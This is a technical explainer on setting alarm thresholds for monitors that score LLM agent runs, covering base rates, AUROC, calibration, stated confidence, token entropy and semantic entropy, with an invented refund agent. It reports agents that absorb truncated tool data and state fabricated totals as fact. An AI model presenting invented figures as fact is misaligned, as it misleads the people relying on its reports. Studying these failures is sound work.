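# Setting thresholds for automated detection and repair of failures in LLM agent outputs

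## How an agent's failures are detected and repaired

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model works through a task in several steps. At each step it can call a tool, such as a database query or a payment service, and read the result before choosing the next step. Agents still fail often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The paper's notion of reliability includes consistent results across repeated attempts and confidence that matches actual success.

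One way to handle an agent's failures is to run a second program alongside it. This program computes a score meant to indicate how likely the agent's work is to be wrong. When the score crosses a set threshold, the program raises an alarm, which triggers either a repair, such as a retry or correction, or a handoff to a person. A badly placed threshold can make even a good score almost useless.

### One refund request, step by step

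OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model with tools and written instructions. It describes a run as a loop that continues until an exit condition is met, such as a reply with no tool call, an error, or a maximum number of turns. The guide suggests refund approval as one use. The refund agent described below is invented, and all its figures are illustrative.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on two damaged items that cost $55 and $30. A run is one attempt at handling this request, from the customer's message to the agent's last output. The agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, issues the refund, and sends a confirmation.

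Success here means that the payment was made, and the agent's closing message is poor evidence of that. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic's refund example includes a check that the refund has the status "processed". A failure is therefore a run whose final result is wrong or incomplete by the task's own standard, whatever the agent says in its last message.

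Nobody has checked the outcome while the agent is still running, and in live use nobody may ever check it, so the program uses the score instead. Suppose the refund agent's score runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.60. After the identity check, the score is 0.08. The order lookup then returns an incomplete record that lists only the first item, and the agent prepares to pay $55. The record is much shorter than the order records in past successful runs, so the score rises to 0.71 and the program raises an alarm. It halts the run before the payment, discards everything from the lookup onward, and has the agent look up the order again. This time the record lists both items, and the agent pays $85. If the second attempt had also raised an alarm, the program would have escalated the request to a clerk. OpenAI recommends handing over to a person when an agent exceeds its retry limit. It also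 recommends human oversight of high-risk actions such as large refunds, at least until people have some confidence in the agent.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built and tested a loop of this kind. The monitor scores every step from what an outside observer can record: the step's text, the model's token probabilities where available, and the tools it called. Dubey fits the monitor on successful runs only. To set the threshold, Dubey takes a separate group of successful runs and records the highest score in each. With a false alarm budget of 5%, the threshold is the value that 95% of those highest scores stay below. The repair experiments instead used exact checks on a run's results to flag it. A flagged run goes back to the last step at which the agent gathered facts, and the agent continues afresh from there.

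Going back several steps makes sense because the symptom tends to appear well after the error that caused it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, examined 83 failed runs of a banking agent on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In 78 of them the agent had taken a wrong action or left out a required one. The earliest such error came a median of four required steps before the final failure and was followed by an average of 3.2 further violated checks. Retrying only the last step would usually leave the cause in place. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a run, unlike program code, can change the outside world in ways that are hard to undo. If the refund alarm had come after the payment step, the customer would already have received the wrong amount, and repeating the steps could have paid some of it twice.

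### Kinds of failure

Several research groups have listed types of agent failures, and their lists overlap but use different names. *Sentry* (2026) has one class for actions that the environment cannot execute, one for runs that make no progress, and one for claims or plans that the agent's observations do not support. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures by where in the run they appear, so stopping too early and repeating a step both count as control-flow failures. The seven kinds of failure below differ a lot in the evidence they leave for a score to detect, which is the useful distinction for setting thresholds.

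| Kind of failure | Illustrative example in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Stopping silently | The run ends after the order lookup, with no payment and no reply. |
| Looping | The agent sends the same malformed payment call eight times. |
| Cascading tool errors | The login to the order system fails, and every later call that needs the order fails too. |
| Drifting from the goal | The customer asked for a refund, and the agent arranges an exchange. |
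| Absorbing corrupted content | The order record arrives incomplete, and the agent refunds one item out of two. |
| Inventing a figure | The agent refunds $79, an amount that no tool returned and no calculation supports. |
| Passing on a wrong but plausible value | The order system lists $58 for an order that cost $85, and the agent refunds $58. |

Loops and cascades are easy to spot because repeated calls and error messages pile up in the record. A silent stop may show nothing unusual until the run is over. Silent stops may also be common. Dubey ran agents 30 times at a high sampling temperature (which makes the model's output more random) without planting any faults, and 7 of the 11 failures were silent stops. The sample is tiny, but a five-line check for a final step that was empty or a bare tool call caught all seven.

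Failures are harder to detect when a tool returns corrupted content. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents over 2,100 runs with planted tool faults. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When the operating system refused permission to read a file, 78% of runs ended with the agent reporting no result, which is still a failure but is easy to detect. When a tool returned truncated but plausible data, 38% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. In one of these runs, the agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the true total was $48,750.

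Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion". One might expect agents to make things up after a string of failed retries, but the agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated least, in 7% of runs. Where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. So a score built on retries and error messages has almost nothing to work with, and a check that the answer agrees with the tool outputs can pass as well, because the answer does agree with the rows that arrived. (These percentages describe how agents respond to a fault once somebody has planted it. They don't show how often such faults occur in service.)

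The last row of the table, a wrong number in the correct format, is the most extreme case. The error leaves no trace in the run, and Dubey concludes that no monitor of the run's own record can detect it. Detecting it requires comparing the number with an outside source, such as the bank's record of the original payment. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold treats a failing run and a successful run alike if they have the same score.

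### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests, and 200 of the runs would fail if nothing intervened. The base failure rate is then 20%. The detector has a detection rate of 80%, meaning that it raises an alarm on 80% of the failing runs, and a false alarm rate of 10%, meaning that it raises one on 10% of the successful runs. The illustrative counts are:

| | Run would fail | Run would succeed | Total |
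|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 caught | 80 false alarms | 240 |
| No alarm | 40 missed | 720 passed | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 alarms, 160 are correct and 80 are false. A third of the alarms are therefore false, while the false alarm rate is 10% because it is measured against the 800 successful runs. These two figures are easy to confuse. The columns show how runs would end without repair, because repair can make a run in the left-hand column succeed or one in the right-hand column fail.

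Now let the agent improve until only 20 runs in 1,000 fail, a base failure rate of 2%, and leave the detector exactly as it was. It catches 16 of the 20 failing runs and raises 98 false alarms on the 980 successful ones. Only 16 of 114 alarms are right, about one in seven. The detector has not deteriorated in any way; there are simply far fewer failures to find. With $p$ for the base failure rate, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false alarm rate,

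$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}.$$

The same relation is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds of failure, $p/(1-p)$, times the ratio $D/F$, which is 8 for this detector. At a 20% failure rate, the odds of failure are 1 to 4, and the odds that an alarm is correct are 2 to 1. At a 2% failure rate, they are 1 to 49 and 8 to 49. For two in three alarms to be correct at the 2% failure rate, a detector that still catches 80% of failures would need a false alarm rate of about 0.8%.

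Overall accuracy obscures all of this. At the 2% failure rate, the detector classifies 898 of the 1,000 runs correctly, while a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 980 correctly.

Test collections contain far more failures than most companies would tolerate in a live agent, so the share of alarms that are right will look much better in the research than it would in service. In AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of agent runs on which Dubey tested the monitor, 771 of the 1,882 runs are failures. In the fault experiments of Kaynar and colleagues, between 32% and 81% of runs missed the correct answer, depending on the agent. Detection and false alarm rates carry over to live agents more safely because each comes from a single column of the table, though they can also shift when the mix of failures changes. In one of Dubey's comparisons, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised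 alarms on 11 of 63 successful runs, or 17%. If an agent failed in 2% of its runs, roughly 6% of the alarms from a monitor with those rates would be right.

### Moving the threshold

The 80% and the 10% belong to one threshold. A lower threshold catches more failing runs and raises more false alarms; a higher one does the reverse. For the refund agent at its original 20% failure rate, three thresholds might give these illustrative results:

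| Threshold | Failing runs caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100 (50%) | 16 (2%) | 86% |
| 0.60 | 160 (80%) | 80 (10%) | 67% |
| 0.35 | 186 (93%) | 240 (30%) | 44% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the corner where no run raises an alarm and ends at the corner where every run does. An uninformative score would give a straight diagonal line between the two corners.

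AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a worse score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect ordering. Rabanser and colleagues compute it from agents' stated confidence. They pair every success with every failure and take the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. The refund example has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.91, which means about 145,000 of the pairs are in the right order.

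AUROC is useful for comparing two scores before a threshold is set, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold. It depends only on the order of the runs, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, even though a threshold of 0.60 would then catch many more runs. It also covers the whole curve, including parts with a false alarm rate of 50% or more, where few operators would work. Choosing a point on the curve depends on the base failure rate and how serious a miss is, and AUROC takes neither into account.

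In Dubey's tests on two outside collections, the monitor ranked runs about equally well but caught very different shares of the failures. Its AUROC was 0.745 on AFTraj-2K and 0.779 on ATBench, a collection of runs with safe and unsafe labels. At the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 31% of the unsafe runs in ATBench and 4.8% of the failures in AFTraj-2K. Random alarms on 5% of runs would catch about as many of the AFTraj-2K failures. Dubey's explanation is that the monitor's score accumulates evidence over several steps, and 61% of the AFTraj-2K failures end within three steps of their onset. Many failing runs could therefore score higher than the typical successful run and still end before their scores came near the threshold.

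### Calibrating a probability and setting a threshold

scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the user guide to a widely used machine-learning library, compares the two tasks to a weather forecast. Estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem, and deciding whether to take an umbrella is a separate one. By default the library's classifiers predict a class when its probability exceeds 0.5, a rule that the guide itself calls unsuitable for most uses. In an insurance example from the guide the best threshold turns out to be around 0.02. The predicted probabilities and the ROC curve are the same at either threshold, and only the decisions change.

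Probability calibration is part of the forecasting half. It adjusts a score so that among outputs given a 30% chance of failure, about 30% fail. The threshold table shows that the refund score has not been calibrated. Of the 124 runs between the thresholds of 0.60 and 0.85, 60 fail, so a score of around 0.7 corresponds to a failure chance of about 48%. Calibration would relabel 0.7 as 0.48. As long as the relabelling keeps the runs in order, the ROC curve and the AUROC do not change, and an operator who relabels the threshold in the same way gets alarms on the same runs.

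Rabanser and colleagues therefore report calibration and discrimination (their name for what AUROC measures) separately. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. A score that gave every refund run a 20% chance of failure would be perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the runs do fail, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and any threshold would flag either all the runs or none.

The word "calibration" can be confusing in this literature because it need not involve probabilities. Dubey recalibrates a monitor by refitting it, including its threshold, on successful runs from the new deployment. Similarly, a calibration set is a collection of labelled past runs used to set a threshold, whether or not the score has been converted into a probability. Those runs have to be separate from the ones used to train the score. The scikit-learn documentation warns against using the same data for both, because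 the threshold may overfit the training examples and perform worse on new ones.

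## Confidence and consistency scores for a single output

The easiest evidence to get about an output comes from the model that produced it. An operator can ask the model how confident it is, read the probabilities it assigned to its own words, or run it several times on the same input and compare the answers. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) finds that no theory connects a model's stated confidence to its chance of being right, that many providers do not reliably expose the probabilities, and that repeated runs are expensive.

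Nearly all the evidence comes from single questions with single answers. The closest equivalent in an agent is one step or one message, and combining step scores into a score for a whole run is a separate problem.

### Asking the model for its confidence

To get a stated confidence, the operator prompts the model to give a confidence from 0 to 100 alongside its answer. A program then extracts the number, divides it by 100, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a score that rises with the chance of failure. For example, a refund agent that proposes $55 with 90% confidence gets a score of 0.10. The method works with any model that returns text and uses a few extra tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes).

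*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares three ways to get a model to state its confidence in an answer. In the first, the model gives a single number, which is the easiest to use, but the model may consider only the answer it already prefers. In the second, the model gives two candidate answers with a probability for each, and the higher probability is the score. In the third, the model assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across several candidates, including "None of the above" on open questions, so giving more probability to an alternative leaves less for the chosen answer.

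In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence with values such as "61%", according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Models without such training did poorly. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that most stated values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. The average expected calibration error for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna exceeded 0.377. This error is calculated by grouping answers into bins by confidence, then averaging the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy, with larger bins given more weight. A value of 0.377 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 38 percentage points on average.

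When an agent states only a few distinct confidence values, there are only a few useful places to set a threshold. As an illustration, suppose that across its 800 successful runs, the refund agent states 100% confidence in 200, 95% in 500, and 90% or less in 100. An alarm on everything at or below 90% gives a false alarm rate of 12.5%. Raising the threshold to 95% increases the rate to 75%, and no threshold gives a rate in between.

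Overconfidence has persisted in newer models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Training may contribute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are commonly rewarded only for a correct final answer, so they get no reward for expressing doubt. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and measured its confidence with a small classifier on its internal activations. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54% to 62%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.101 to 0.130. They also tested a method that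 rewards a model for stating accurate confidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, the resulting model was right 38% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.562. Since it was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence must have been about 94%.

If a model states its confidence in words, those words must be converted to numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) finds that models use phrases such as "very likely" differently from people, so tables of what people mean by them do not apply to models. The paper's method, VOCAL, learns a mapping for the model and reached an AUROC of 0.717 on science questions with Qwen2.5-72B. Rescaling methods such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression can correct confidence scores that are too high, but they cannot separate answers that have the same score.

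### Reading the token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one. The probability of a whole output $s$ given the input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $N$ chosen tokens, which is easier to handle as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log p(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

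Longer outputs almost always have lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the output's probability by a number below 1. Perplexity, $\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{N}\log p(s \mid x)\right)$, corrects for length by averaging the log probabilities over the $N$ tokens. It equals 1 when the model was certain of every token. A third option is to use only the probability of the least likely token.

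These scores can move in different directions. Suppose the refund agent writes a reply of five tokens with probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.99, 0.50 and 0.97, where the fourth token is the amount. Now add twenty tokens of routine politeness, each with a probability of 0.99. The illustrative scores are:

| Reply | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens | 0.45 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
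| With twenty routine tokens | 0.37 | 1.04 | 0.50 |

The amount is as doubtful as before, but the sequence probability now makes the reply look worse and perplexity makes it look much better. The lowest token probability is unchanged, although in a long output it may well belong to an unusual word that has nothing to do with the amount.

Entropy also uses the tokens that the model did not choose. It measures how widely a probability distribution is spread, and at position $i$ it equals $-\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$, summed over the vocabulary. If the model gives the amounts 85 and 55 a probability of 0.50 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it gives 85 a probability of 0.50 and fifty other amounts 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65 nats, even though the chosen token, 85, has the same probability in both cases. The usual score is the average entropy over all positions.

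These scores require no extra generation, which makes them attractive for an agent with many steps. But Oh and colleagues note that most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities. Even when an interface returns the probabilities of the chosen tokens, computing exact entropy requires the full distribution at every position.

The signal is often weak as well. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measured entropy in long stories written by two Qwen3 models and found that it was 12% higher for one model and 19% higher for the other in passages with consistency errors than in the whole text. These are differences between averages, so many faulty passages could still have ordinary entropy. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), four token-probability scores, including sequence probability, perplexity and mean entropy, had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.63 on one benchmark. The model was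 Llama-3.2-1B, which is far smaller than the models companies are likely to use as agents.

Long reasoning makes averaging worse, for the same reason politeness did in the refund reply. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions and found that confident filler diluted the average entropy of the reasoning. Using only the answer token avoided the dilution, but by that point the reasoning had all but settled the answer, so the model gave it nearly all the probability whether it was right or wrong.

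It therefore matters which tokens a score covers and how it combines them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) audits published comparisons for these details. A claim that "token probability" performs better or worse than stated confidence means little unless the reader knows whether the score covered the final answer or the whole response.

### Comparing repeated samples

Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. A model may split probability between "You will receive $85" and "Your refund is $85", which lowers the probability of each wording even when the amount is not in doubt. Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings avoids this problem.

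Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced repeated sampling as a way to get better answers. They had a model write out its reasoning many times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% to 74.4% on a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. They observed that 5 or 10 samples give most of the gain, and that questions with more agreement were more often answered correctly, so low agreement could serve as a warning. With $K$ sampled answers $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ and the most common answer $\hat a$, the majority share is

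$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the refund agent drafts its reply eight times from the same order record. Five drafts offer $85, two offer $55 and one offers $79. The majority share, 5/8 or 62.5%, describes only the most common answer. If the agent is about to send one of the $55 drafts, only 25% of the samples agree with it, and an operator who wants to check that output should use this lower figure.

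Answers that are numbers or letters are easy to compare, but free text needs a test for whether two answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) provides such a test and uses it to compute a score called semantic entropy. The procedure samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if a separate, smaller language model classifies each as implying the other in the context of the question.

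In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, into one group with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. If the second answer had been "Rome", the entropy would have stayed at 0.94 because no two answers would have shared a meaning.

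The formula is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning group $c$. The original version adds up the sequence probabilities of the answers in each group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also give a version for models that return only text, in which $p(c)$ is simply the group's share of the samples. For the eight refund drafts,

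$$\text{SE} = -\left(\tfrac{5}{8}\ln\tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{2}{8}\ln\tfrac{2}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8}\ln\tfrac{1}{8}\right) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

The semantic entropy of eight outputs is 0 if all eight agree and 2.08 if all eight differ. Unlike the majority share, it depends on how the minority splits. Groups of 5 and 3 have an entropy of 0.66, and groups of 5, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 1.07, although the majority share is 62.5% in both cases.

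Both scores depend on how the drafts are grouped. Suppose the judging model wrongly groups "We'll refund your damaged goods, $55 in total" with "We'll refund your damaged goods, $85 in total". The groups become 7 and 1, the majority share rises to 87.5% and the entropy drops to 0.38. An alarm threshold of 0.5 nats would then miss a case that the correct grouping would have flagged. If differences in wording instead split the five $85 drafts into groups of 3 and 2, the entropy rises to 1.32 and the majority share falls to 37.5%.

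Both kinds of grouping error happen in practice. Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier by hand on 300 generated answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one question set and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a false alarm on a question about the launch date of a television service, which occurred because the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups.

Some newer scores avoid all-or-nothing grouping. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) instead gives each pair of samples a similarity weight from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same meaning). These weights form a matrix. If the matrix is a valid kernel, dividing it by the number of samples makes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and the von Neumann entropy is $-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$. If the weights are all 1 within the three refund groups and 0 between them, the eigenvalues are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8 and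 the result is again 0.90. If the $85 and $55 drafts have a similarity of 0.5, the score drops only slightly, to 0.80, whereas the same uncertain judgement could have cut it to 0.38 under hard grouping.

Most of the extra computation goes into generating the additional samples. Eight drafts take eight generations instead of one, and a reasoning model produces a full chain of reasoning each time. Grouping the answers adds much less. Eight answers make 28 pairs, but each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group, so the refund drafts require between 9 and 17 comparisons, depending on their order. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the judging model with distances between vectors that represent the answers' meanings. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts the entropy from the model's internal activations, which avoids repeated sampling but requires access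 to those activations.

| Score | What the operator needs | Extra cost for one output |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens, or one short call |
| Sequence probability, perplexity, least likely token | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | None |
| Mean token entropy | Probabilities of all tokens at each position | None |
| Majority share | Text | $K-1$ more generations |
| Semantic entropy from counts | Text | $K-1$ more generations, plus grouping |
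| Semantic entropy from probabilities | Text and token probabilities | $K-1$ more generations, plus grouping |
| Von Neumann entropy | Text | $K-1$ more generations, plus a comparison of every pair |

For an agent, this overhead recurs at every step. Ten steps with eight samples each take 80 generations instead of 10, and Oh and colleagues consider the approach infeasible for long tasks. Sampling only before high-stakes actions would take fewer generations. The system also has to compare proposed actions before carrying any of them out, because otherwise it could make the same payment eight times.

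### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

In the earlier refund request, the order lookup returned only one of the two damaged items. If the agent drafts eight replies from this record, all eight may well offer $55, which is $30 too little. The majority share is then 100% and the semantic entropy is 0, the best possible values on both scores. Neither score detects silent ingestion of bad data, because resampling repeats only the model's part of the work and reuses the same faulty record.

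The same thing happens when the error comes from the model itself. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They explicitly exclude errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and got an AUROC of only 0.58. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, with a lot of overlap between the two groups.

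*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which semantic entropy, computed from 15 samples per question, had an AUROC of 0.882 on errors where the samples disagreed and 0.461 on errors where they all gave the same wrong answer. The second figure follows almost directly from the definition, because entropy is about 0 when every sample agrees, and correct answers can't score lower than that. More worryingly, larger models made these unanimous errors at least as often as smaller ones. The 2026 paper itself finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, which would make agreement less useful for the reasoning models that now run most agents.

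*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest audit of agreement as a confidence score. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for a total of 265,000 samples, on GPQA Diamond and a set of competition mathematics problems. Agreement was positively correlated with correctness in every condition, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59 (1 would be perfect). On GPQA, when at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

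The largest model's majority answer was wrong on 52% of all GPQA questions, and keeping only high-agreement answers lowered that error rate by just four points. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same filter lowered the error rate from 42% to 28%. In a smaller check, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 37% to 20% and that of the larger Claude Opus 4.7 from 42% to 36%. In both families, the largest model gave the most consistent answers, and the filter reduced its error rate the least. Ding warns that some GPQA questions may be ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make confident answers look worse than they are.

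The agreement partly reflected the letters of the answer options rather than the science. When Ding reshuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, though the confidence intervals overlap. The model also avoided option D regardless of its content.

Asking a second company's model doesn't fully solve the problem. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of the shared questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. For Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap was 6 out of 12, which was not statistically significant.

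### When the samples disagree and all are acceptable

Open-ended work produces the opposite error. Before approving a refund, the agent might reasonably ask the customer for a photo or look up the order. If four of eight samples ask for the photo and four look up the order, the majority share is 50% and the entropy is 0.69, slightly worse than the scores for five correct drafts and three identical wrong ones. An entropy threshold low enough to catch those wrong drafts would also flag the harmless choice.

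Long texts have the same difficulty, because two good summaries may cover different facts. To deal with this, Farquhar and colleagues broke 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. They scored each claim by its average semantic entropy over those questions. On 150 labelled claims, this ranked errors better than asking the model whether a claim was true, but it takes many more model calls than sampling the biography again.

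An agent's operator can often use a simpler check that compares only the parts of an output that should be identical, such as the refund amount and the order number. This removes false alarms caused by differences in wording and ordering. It doesn't help when the agent can choose between two sound plans, because disagreement there is only weak evidence of failure.

### Which score ranks outputs best

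In 2024 tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy performed best, with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy without grouping by meaning averaged 0.691. P(True), the probability that the model says an answer is true when asked, averaged 0.698. The models, which included LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now several generations old, and none reasoned at length before answering.

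For reasoning models the order looks different. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with majority share on 17 tasks and three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer. They also tested a combined score, the plain average of that figure and the majority share. The AUROCs were:

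| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Majority share | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Majority share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples with the combined score outperformed eight samples with either score alone, probably because each score makes up for the other's coarseness. With two samples, the majority share can only be 50% or 100%, which divides the questions into two groups, and stated confidence then orders the questions within each group. If both samples agree and state 90% confidence, the combined score is 0.95; if they agree and state 70%, it is 0.85. Going from two samples to eight takes four times as many samples and improves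 performance by only about 0.02 to 0.04.

The averages combine subjects with very different results. On law questions, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.574, barely better than chance. On the competition mathematics problems, agreement between two samples had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with only 0.672 for the two samples' stated confidence, although there were just 60 problems. Ding's correlations were also higher on competition mathematics than on GPQA for every model. The mathematics answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two wrong attempts rarely match by chance, whereas with four options they often do. A refund amount is more like the mathematics answers in this respect, at least when the tools have returned correct data.

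Other comparisons rank the scores differently. Ding compared scores on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini and found rank correlations with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the intervals are so wide that this order could easily be due to chance. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that, in small instruction-tuned models, entropy from a single pass separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. This result need not conflict with that of Del and colleagues, whose models reasoned at length before stating a number and received a prompt designed to make them reflect on their certainty.

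If an operator uses a reasoning model and has no access to token probabilities, a score based on two samples and the model's stated confidence in each is a sensible first one to test. The evidence for this score comes mainly from multiple-choice questions.

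## Scoring a whole run and predicting failure early

The scores described so far each apply to one output, but an alarm concerns a whole run, so the monitoring program has to combine the step scores into a single number. It can use the mean, the worst or the last score, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of step score.

### Combining step scores

Three illustrative refund runs have five steps each, and a higher score means that failure looks more likely. In run A, the order lookup returns an incomplete record and the agent refunds too little. In run B, every step has a slightly raised score, but the agent pays the right amount. In run C, the first lookup returns an error, and the agent repeats the lookup and pays the right amount.

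| Run | Step scores | Mean | Root mean square | Highest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fails | 0.05, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| B, succeeds | 0.25, 0.20, 0.25, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C, succeeds | 0.05, 0.70, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Run A is the only failure, and none of the four rules gives it the worst score. The mean dilutes one bad step among four good ones, and longer runs dilute it further. The last step carries no trace of the lookup. The highest score keeps that trace, but it also keeps the error in run C from which the agent recovered, and in a long run every extra step is another chance of a false alarm. The root mean square, which squares the scores before averaging them, is a compromise between the mean and the highest score. (Papers that score confidence instead of failure take the lowest value where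 this table takes the highest, which comes to the same thing.)

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, measured how much the rule for combining turns matters in practice. They ran five models on 478 tasks: 200 from BFCL-v4, which tests tool use over several turns, and 278 from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. They computed the probability of the agent's action in each turn (its tool call or its message to the customer), then combined these probabilities in different ways.

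For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, the mean over turns gave an AUROC of 0.725 and the first turn alone gave 0.228, using the same runs and token probabilities. The model failed only 23 of the 114 tasks, but the 95% intervals (roughly ±0.15 and ±0.10) do not overlap. An AUROC of 0.228 means that the failing runs usually had the more probable first turn, so an operator who reversed the score would get 0.772, which is better than the mean. But the same reversal would make the score worse for GPT-4o mini, where the first turn gave 0.61 and the mean gave 0.38 on the same tasks. Of the 240 AUROCs for token-probability scores in the main comparison, 91 were below 0.5, but only 21 had intervals entirely below it.

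One likely cause is that token probabilities depend on the kind of text as well as on its quality. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show a run in which a model gave low probabilities to tool calls that were correct, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary sentences. Their remedy, which they call progress advantage, compares two versions of the same model. It is proportional to

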